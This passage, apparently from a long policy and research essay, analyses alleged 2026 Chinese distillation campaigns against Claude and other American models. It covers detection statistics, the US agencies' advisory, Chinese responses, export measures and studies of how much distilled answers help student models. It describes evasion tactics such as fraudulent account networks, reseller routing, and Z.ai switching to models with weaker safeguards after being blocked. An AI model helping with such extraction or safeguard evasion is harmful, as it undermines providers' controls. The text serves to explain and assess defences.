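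Usage may have varied widely between accounts. If 1,000 of the accounts handled 90 percent of the traffic, each of them sent about 576 requests a day, while the other 24,000 each sent fewer than three. Accounts that Anthropic banned early would also have sent more requests per day while they were active. If a typical account was active for only nine days, it sent 128 requests a day.

Anthropic's September report makes it possible to do the same calculation for other campaigns.

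| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Z.ai, cleaning collected material | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |

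Nobody types 850 questions a day, but many honest businesses run programs that call Claude automatically and can send far more. So even at Alibaba's peak, the number of requests from one account would not have shown that anyone was distilling Claude.

The content of a single request is hardly more revealing. In February Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt it had seen in these campaigns. The prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of innocent customers might ask the same. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

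Likelihood ratios explain how such weak evidence can add up. Suppose a distiller is only 0.1 percent more likely than an ordinary customer to send each request. Together, 10,000 independent requests would have a likelihood ratio of about 22,000, but these requests are not independent, because one program probably wrote them all. An insurance company that asks Claude to summarize 10,000 claims also sends 10,000 nearly identical prompts. But it has no reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts under different names, so coordination between accounts is much better evidence of distillation than repetition is.

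### Why the agencies want pooled records

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

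One of the agencies' three main recommendations was that model developers, cloud companies and services that resell model access should compare their records. The agencies wrote that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across many providers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A provider that stops seeing a campaign's requests may therefore think the campaign has ended when it has moved to other providers.

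Suppose a company sends 30,000 similar requests a day, 5,000 through each of six providers, and each provider investigates only when it sees more than 10,000 similar requests in a day. None of them will investigate, although the combined traffic is three times the limit. AI companies need to add up requests over time, as nuclear inspectors do with losses of material, and also across providers.

Anthropic's September report describes a case where this would have mattered. Z.ai wanted to make its models better at finding security flaws, so it used another American company's best model to solve problems and Claude mainly to grade the solutions. From its own records, each company could see only its own model's part of the process.

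Pooling account records wouldn't expose every campaign. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, bought transcripts from data vendors. Real users had asked Claude their own questions through intermediaries, which saved the conversations and sold them, so SenseTime didn't need an account to get them.

Resellers make it harder to tell who is responsible for the traffic. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so intermediaries known as "transfer stations" provide access there through a gray market. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among their customers, some of whom pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because some of them sell their customers' conversations to AI companies. In February Anthropic described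 one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Investigators who attribute a whole network to one company will therefore exaggerate that company's campaign and may count ordinary users' requests as part of it.

### What the companies knew

The use of false identities is strong evidence that a user knew about Anthropic's regional restrictions, but much weaker evidence of distillation. Anyone in China who wants to use Claude has to hide where they are, including a student with no interest in training a model.

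The companies' responses to being blocked are more informative. Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A company that had misunderstood the rules would have had good reason to stop, or at least to ask Anthropic why it had lost access. Z.ai first tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When safeguards frustrated that attempt, Z.ai's employees switched to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This looks much like the probing that Schelling described, since Z.ai responded to an obstacle by looking for an easier way to do the same thing.

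Anthropic reported that MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. A company that only wanted to make money from reselling AI would probably have included its own products. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built the service to collect users' exchanges with the American models for training. That seems likely, although the evidence Anthropic described is circumstantial.

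If Anthropic's account is accurate, several of these companies acted in bad faith toward it, but most of the rules they broke were terms of service, the conditions a company sets for its customers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. An American company can close the account of a customer who breaks such terms, and may be able to sue, but the violation doesn't break a promise made by the Chinese government.

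Anthropic says the resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. This is worse than a breach of contract, because theft of that kind is a crime almost everywhere. But Anthropic attributes the thefts mainly to the resellers, and buying access from them is different from stealing it. To hold Alibaba or Moonshot responsible for the thefts, a prosecutor would need evidence that the company's employees knew how the resellers got their accounts.

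### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The joint advisory's most serious claim about Beijing is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that the agencies alleged awareness, not direction, and hedged even that. They specified which models each company had used, so their caution about the government was probably deliberate.

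By September, Beijing almost certainly knew about the campaigns, because American officials had told the Chinese government about them. AsiaOne reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about companies collecting outputs from American models and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. The agencies' claim is therefore informative only if it means that Beijing knew about the campaigns before Washington complained. The advisory's summary doesn't give a date or explain the basis for the judgment.

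Reuters looked for evidence of state direction in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. The government documents encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distill American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies supported distillation as part of a package of policies to spread AI through manufacturing. A government would recommend distillation to make AI cheaper for factories whether or not it wanted companies to copy Claude, so the policy is very weak evidence of a state campaign.

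Some of the traffic that reached Claude is evidence against close state control. Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded requests from a user it assessed as probably connected to the Chinese military. The user had loaded footage of one person in Chengdu from hundreds of surveillance cameras, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for Chinese police. Officials directing the operation would have been very unlikely to let such material go to an American company. They could still have known about the distillation without knowing that customers' data was leaving the country.

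Even if the agencies were right that Beijing knew about the distillation, that would not prove a breach of the 2015 no-theft pledge, because a government can know about a company's conduct and do nothing without supporting it. The American case would be much stronger if Beijing paid for the accounts, shared the collected data with other companies or rewarded a company for successful distillation.

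### Checking the advisory's list

Like Reagan's compliance reports, the advisory lists charges without showing readers most of the evidence. Some entries can be checked against public information about the models, and several of those don't match it.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on September 29. August might count as mid-2025, but late September is outside the stated period, and DeepSeek is unlikely to have had access to either model before its release.

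The list fits the original R1 even less well. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later, including all those from Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already available. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, or they may have applied one range of dates to evidence that continued into the autumn. Either explanation would make the entry careless, but its main accusation could still be true. The entry can't, however, be used to show that the original R1 depended on Claude.

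The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone download, modify and use the model, even commercially. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers and trained on the answers without opening an account or breaking OpenAI's license. Using GPT-oss-20b is therefore not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, though Moonshot might have broken a provider's rules if it reached the model through a hosted service. The list also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs were of little use to a leading AI company for training by 2025.

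The Moonshot list also counts some models twice. Its 18 entries include both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", a popular name for the same Google model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also appears twice, once with "Thinking", a setting that makes the model reason at greater length. Listing a model under two names adds nothing to the charges, whereas the overlapping charges over the SS-25 missile raised different legal questions.

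The agencies and Anthropic also give somewhat different accounts of Moonshot's campaign. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Anthropic's September report doesn't mention Fable when describing Moonshot's campaign, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is the one Z.ai abandoned. The agencies may have had another source, or Moonshot may have bought transcripts from a reseller, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

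These errors don't clear the companies. Most of the models on the lists were commercial products with restrictions on their use, and DeepSeek and Moonshot would still be accused of distilling many of them if the doubtful entries were removed. But mistakes that a reader can find by looking up a release date make it harder to trust the entries that outsiders can't check.

The advisory and Anthropic's reports are also not independent. Anthropic shared its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have based part of their advisory on the same records, and treating the two as separate confirmations may count some evidence twice. However, Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's September report, and StepFun appears only in the advisory, so the agencies must have had some information that Anthropic didn't publish. OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek are better corroboration, because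 they concern activity on a different company's systems.

The agencies concluded, partly from the scale of the campaigns, that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Scale alone can't establish that, because a company might collect a lot of data and get little from it. How much the campaigns narrowed the capability gap is a separate question.

### The Chinese replies

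None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, since companies often say nothing when a foreign government may be about to punish them. Alibaba also didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and People Matters reported that weeks later it still had not publicly addressed the accusations.

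Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from July 10 because it worried that the tool contained markers that identified users in China, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*. The instruction suggests that some employees had been using a product Anthropic doesn't offer in China. It doesn't show whether they used it for distillation, because programmers at many companies use Claude Code for ordinary work.

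China's Commerce Ministry responded on the companies' behalf in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal support and amounted to a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones to depend on distillation.

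The argument about timing isn't very persuasive. If Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, a company can begin distilling almost as soon as a model appears. It can also use the data to improve a model it has already mostly trained.

The ministry's charge of a double standard is stronger. Anthropic acknowledged that American developers regularly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. After Anthropic's February report, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American AI companies had also trained their models on huge amounts of writing without asking the people who wrote it, so their objections when others learn from their products can sound selective.

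The main difference between these cases is permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that explicitly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic gave Alibaba no such permission. The ministry's comparison would be stronger if American companies had used false identities to collect answers from Chinese models whose owners prohibited it, but the ministry gave no example of that in its statement.

The ministry replied to the September advisory in similar terms. It called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article itself complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The complaint is partly fair, because the advisory contains many specific assertions but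 few records that an outsider could test.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Beijing thus maintained that the accusations were baseless and that the conduct was normal. Both claims can be true, but the second defends only distillation that the model's owner allows, and China had not explained the fraudulent accounts.

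### Washington looks for a response

American officials found it easier to accuse the companies than to punish them. The April memo promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop good defenses and "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren mocked this as a commitment to think about doing something. In June, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) noted that existing export controls didn't cover large-scale unauthorized distillation.

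The Commerce Department could have put the companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. A government committee had already judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but Freifeld reported in June that the department was holding off to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. According to Uren, more than 100 Chinese companies had been due to go on the list. The Pentagon did add Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June, which Alibaba is challenging. Reagan's advisers had also struggled to agree on a response to Krasnoyarsk, but in that case the Soviet Union had clearly broken a treaty.

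The most drastic American measure that summer came on June 12, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, because officials feared that military intelligence services in China and elsewhere might use them. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren thought such controls probably would have stopped Chinese companies from distilling the models, but only because nobody could use them.

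The agencies' September advisory recommended that providers who suspect malicious distillation slightly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training, without telling the suspect. The Next Web pointed out that an innocent customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The scale of that problem depends on the accuracy of the detection. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that a detection system Anthropic introduced in October has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applied to accounts, checking a million innocent ones could still flag up to 1,000. In O'Neill's terms, a wrong accusation may do little harm to someone using Claude to plan a vacation but great harm to a hospital using it to review medical records. A provider that openly suspends an account at least gives its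 owner a chance to explain.

Anthropic also limited suspicious accounts' use of its models and began charging for some malicious requests even when they produced no usable answer. It said that with its new measures in place, others could extract 90 to 99 percent less of its models' reasoning. It admitted the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic urged other American companies to adopt similar defenses, since distillers could otherwise move to whichever service had the weakest protection, as Z.ai had already done.

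Congress was considering several measures by then. On October 1 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using AI models from certain foreign companies or buying software built on them. The Senate's defense bill included a similar ban for the Pentagon that would also cover models substantially derived from restricted Chinese ones. Both proposals would reduce the companies' sales to the American government but would not directly stop them from collecting American models' answers. Neither had become law by mid-October, and no Chinese developer of openly available models had been added to the Entity List over distillation.

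A bipartisan bill announced on October 22 dealt with distillation more directly. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, develop guidance on countering these campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

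On November 19, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to limit Chinese companies' access to large numbers of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. The rule doesn't prohibit distillation, but a company needs computing power to train a model on the answers it collects. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

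The Business Times also reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing a large new model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Three days before the report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

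## 2025–2026: how much capability the small transfers add up to

If Z.ai fell behind schedule because it could no longer collect enough answers from American models, those answers were useful to it. But neither one anonymous explanation of a missed deadline nor a count of exchanges can show how useful they were.

### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To distill a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer sends it prompts and saves the answers. The developer then takes a second model, the student, through each answer one token at a time and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choices more probable. The training tries to minimize

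loss = −Σ log *p*

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose, and the sum covers every token in the answers. A token to which the student gave a 1 percent chance adds 4.6 to the loss, while one to which it gave a 50 percent chance adds only 0.7. The student therefore changes most where the teacher surprises it.

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for tokens the teacher didn't choose. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American companies' paid services don't reveal enough for this. A Chinese developer sees only the chosen tokens. That may not matter much, since *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that training on the chosen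 tokens alone was competitive with training on the probabilities. Training on the tokens raised the average score of four small models on GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test, from 26.25 to 31.06 percent, about six points above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

DeepSeek ran one of the most informative experiments and described it in its January 2025 paper on R1. It started with two copies of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one on a set of about 800,000 examples that included R1's answers, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct results.

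| Test | Trained on R1's answers | Trained by its own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The distilled copy scored highest on every test, but DeepSeek had to create R1 first and could see all of its reasoning. American companies usually hide or summarize their models' reasoning. DeepSeek thought that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

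In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data, training another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 advanced chips. The model's score on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent, and to 56.7 percent when they made it reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave 53.3 percent, only one more correct answer than the 50 percent result. But 1,000 examples picked at random gave 36.7 percent, so the choice of examples mattered more than the number.

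The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a company gained. Once a student model has learned what it can from 1,000 good examples, another 58,000 may add almost nothing. The value of additional examples should fall more slowly in a campaign that covers many different skills, because examples of programming don't repeat what the model learned from examples of chemistry.

### Weak students gain more

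The same kind of training can greatly improve one model and do nothing for another. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested one of Meta's small Llama models on grade-school math problems. The model solved 0.76 percent of them before training and 3.43 percent after training on problems and their final answers. After training on worked solutions from Gemini, Claude or GPT, it solved between 52 and 55 percent. On harder competition problems, it solved 11.25 percent after training on final answers alone and 16.33 percent after training on Claude's solutions, which helped the most of the three.

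Much of the gain on the easy problems probably came from teaching the model to set out its work, which its developer could do without Claude. Meta's own fully trained version of the same small model scored about 78 percent on them, so the jump probably overstates how much knowledge came from the American models.

A stronger student model in *DistillGuard* (2026) did not improve after training on a teacher's responses to 10,000 prompts. It scored 68.4 percent on MATH-500 before the training and 67.8 percent afterward. When it was trained on only the final answers, without the reasoning, its score fell to 31.4 percent, so a company that carelessly trains on collected answers can make its model worse.

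In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that student models trained on ChatGPT's outputs could copy its style well enough to impress human judges but barely improved on tasks missing from the copied data. Training on reasoning traces has since made distillation much more effective for mathematics, but students still can't do everything their teachers can.

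*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) shows how this happens, using puzzles in which a model must look up four-digit numbers and combine them in the right order. A student model trained on its own attempts, with guidance from the teacher, followed the procedure perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, giving 0135 instead of 8135, for example. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's output remembered the numbers but combined them in the wrong order on a new kind of puzzle.

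Another weakness is that developers usually keep only the teacher's successful attempts, so the student never sees a solution to the hardest problems. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) found that training on such data raised the accuracy of individual tool calls, such as a request to look up a customer's record, by 25 percentage points, but none of the models completed more whole tasks. One wrong step can ruin a long task, so even a large improvement in the average step may not change the final result.

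Distilled models can also fail when a familiar problem appears in a new form. *Probing to Refine* (2026) gives the example of a model that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but not 3 + 2 = 5.

In its April memo, the White House wrote that models built through unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and pointed to the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can overtake the original because its developer keeps training it. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within the company.

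### How small savings multiply

Employees who change jobs can carry algorithmic insights with them, and the value of these combines differently, by multiplying. Suppose an engineer knows a method that cuts the computing needed to train a model by 15 percent, so a company that uses it needs 85 percent as much as before. With five independent methods like this, the company would need 0.85⁵, or 44 percent, as much, so its chips could do the work of about 2.25 times as many. With ten, they could do the work of about 5 times as many.

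In practice, methods often overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements to small language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times the efficiency of an older type of model, but the combination achieved only 7.9 times. If overlap reduced the hypothetical savings by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, five methods would give about 1.7 times the efficiency and ten about 3 times, which is still a large gain from ten pieces of advice.

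But most past progress came from large changes. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that two of them produced 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The shares in the table follow from their estimates.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
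| Choosing a better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6 times | 12% |

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its DeepMind laboratory published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022, so nobody had to steal either of these large changes. If a company made a discovery that large today and kept it secret, one employee who explained it to a competitor could transfer more capability than dozens of colleagues who shared minor tricks.

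This is a reason to doubt that small leaks explain most of China's progress, but not a strong one. Gundlach and colleagues worked with models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results to far larger ones. They covered nothing after 2023 and left out reinforcement learning. An earlier study estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times, about 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They suggest that many small innovations might account for part of the difference.

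They also found that the value of a method can depend on how much computing its user has. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms and *T* is its computing power. A company with *A* = 10 and *T* = 4 has a capability of 16. Stealing algorithms twice as good would leave it at 16, because it lacks the chips to use them. Doubling its computing power would raise it to 64. Real algorithms aren't this extreme, but a secret from an American company may be worth much less to a competitor with fewer chips.

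The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have invented methods that work best at large scale because they were buying more chips every year. Companies short of chips would then have reason to look for different methods. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that efficiency is a much more central concern for Chinese developers than for American ones, and gave the example of a Moonshot model built to run with less precise numbers. American companies may therefore have had less need to find some of the savings in Chinese models.

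### Three months behind, or eight

Most estimates of the total gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, so these estimates also roughly measure the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open models from the day a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the lag since January 2026 on its own index of many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models could complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs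 on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average lag for Chinese models since 2023.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
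| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Just Security | Chinese models since 2023 | About 7 months |

Open models do better on the public tests, perhaps because their developers prepare for them. Lambert also thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer than they are. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work, though that study's figures predate the latest releases.

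The gap also changes when nobody has gained or lost any knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. A lag that grows for a few weeks after Washington or Anthropic takes a new measure therefore does not show that the measure worked. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make the true gap longer.

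These figures are all backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a company will need to reach today's best score. The two could be very different for a company that depends on copying. It might be three months behind while it can collect answers from Claude, but need a year to make the next three months' worth of progress once it can't.

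tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends mostly on Chinese researchers, chips and data, Chinese companies would keep advancing and catch up. If it depends mostly on American models and chips, they would slow down too. The current gap is compatible with either answer.

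### Why the gap has no shares

Chinese developers have several ways to make up for a shortage of computing power. CNAS (2026), a Washington research center, lists industrial espionage, distillation, and getting more chips by smuggling, renting or making them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds inventing better methods and copying other companies' innovations, many of them published. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, warned that a narrow focus on distillation could draw resources away from defending against threats such as hackers and insiders, who can take algorithmic secrets and training data.

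It would be useful to know how much each of these contributes. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report that favors action against the campaigns, concedes that benchmark scores alone cannot separate Chinese engineering from the gains due to distillation. More scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the contributions depend on each other. Suppose a company's model would get these scores on some test:

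| | Few chips | More chips |
|---|---|---|
| Without copied answers | 40 | 50 |
| With copied answers | 45 | 65 |

The copied answers add 5 points for a company with few chips and 15 for one with more. Extra chips alone add 10 points, so the two together add 25. Ten of those points come only from having both, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the answers and the chips. Including published methods and the company's own research would make 16 combinations to compare, and outsiders see only one of them.

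The comparison with the American frontier also leaves out other reasons a company can fall behind. Amazon's researchers can use American chips legally, yet Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, so part of what now counts as American capability began in China.

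### Is distillation "the core"?

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim about how much distillation contributed. They inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' model development, and said it had significantly shortened that development and reduced its cost.

Lambert disagrees. In February 2026 he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of similar data for fine-tuning, or training on selected examples. He thought the collected data could meaningfully improve a model but wouldn't call it "a crucial factor." He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make any real difference.

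Part of that argument is now out of date, because Anthropic's July figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times as large. If those exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens, though not all of them were necessarily training data.

His main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that copied answers mostly help at the start of fine-tuning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, he explains that the developer then has to put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace learning from its own attempts. He expects distillation to matter less as companies spend more on this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models, similarly describes distilled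 data as a "cold start" and attributes the major gains to reinforcement learning.

Both men have trained models and know how developers use such data, so their judgment is worth more than an inference from traffic. But neither had access to the Chinese companies' training runs. A cold start can also matter more than its share of the work suggests, because the rest of the training can depend on it. Lambert himself thinks copied answers are very useful when a company moves into an area where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

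Their case is stronger if Chinese companies could get a start elsewhere, because distillation would then save them money and time but not determine what they can eventually build. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese experts could write equally good training data, and that companies copy models mainly because it is much cheaper and easier. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the most advanced one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found some support for this at an earlier stage of training, where a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters improved a student's predictions on unfamiliar text by 1.6 percent.

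The answer may also differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that start-ups distill because they lack data, while companies like Alibaba can get data from their other businesses, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big technology companies distilling. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has reported to Alibaba, so companies with plenty of other data evidently still have reason to distill.

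The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5, which the agencies named as a source for it, probably came too late to have any effect. The dates support his view. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was available by June 9, three days before Anthropic switched it off for the rest of the month. That left a few days in June and at most a few weeks in July before Kimi K3's release, enough time to collect answers and do some late fine-tuning but not to build a model around them.

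### DeepSeek's account of its own data

DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, it said the model underlying R1 was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that many of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly.

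Outsiders can't check this because DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. But in the paper's experiments, DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and it still became good at mathematics. This makes it believable that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's reasoning, though it might have used some anyway to save time. The paper is not evidence of what DeepSeek did in 2026.

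The agencies also called DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Newspapers and investors who treated it as the full cost of developing the model were mistaken, whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

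### No kilogram for knowledge

For algorithmic insights, the closest equivalent to the nuclear inspectors' kilogram is the amount of computing saved, which can be converted very roughly into months of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year, and their own figures imply efficiency gains of about 2.1 times a year. Multiplied together, these give a combined growth rate of 8.6 times a year. At that rate, five methods that each save 15 percent would be worth about four and a half months, or three months if their savings overlap.

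That is about as long as Raschka's whole gap, so a few engineers with modest secrets could in theory make a significant difference. But the conversion relies on growth rates that are several years old, and it assumes that the new employer can use every method and hadn't already found any of them. The measure also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers.

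Collected answers are even harder to convert into months of progress. They might advance a model's programming ability by several months without improving its chemistry. A stolen chip design doesn't raise a model's test scores until somebody manufactures the chip. Any total for insights, answers and files would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to weight each kind.

### Experiments that could measure it

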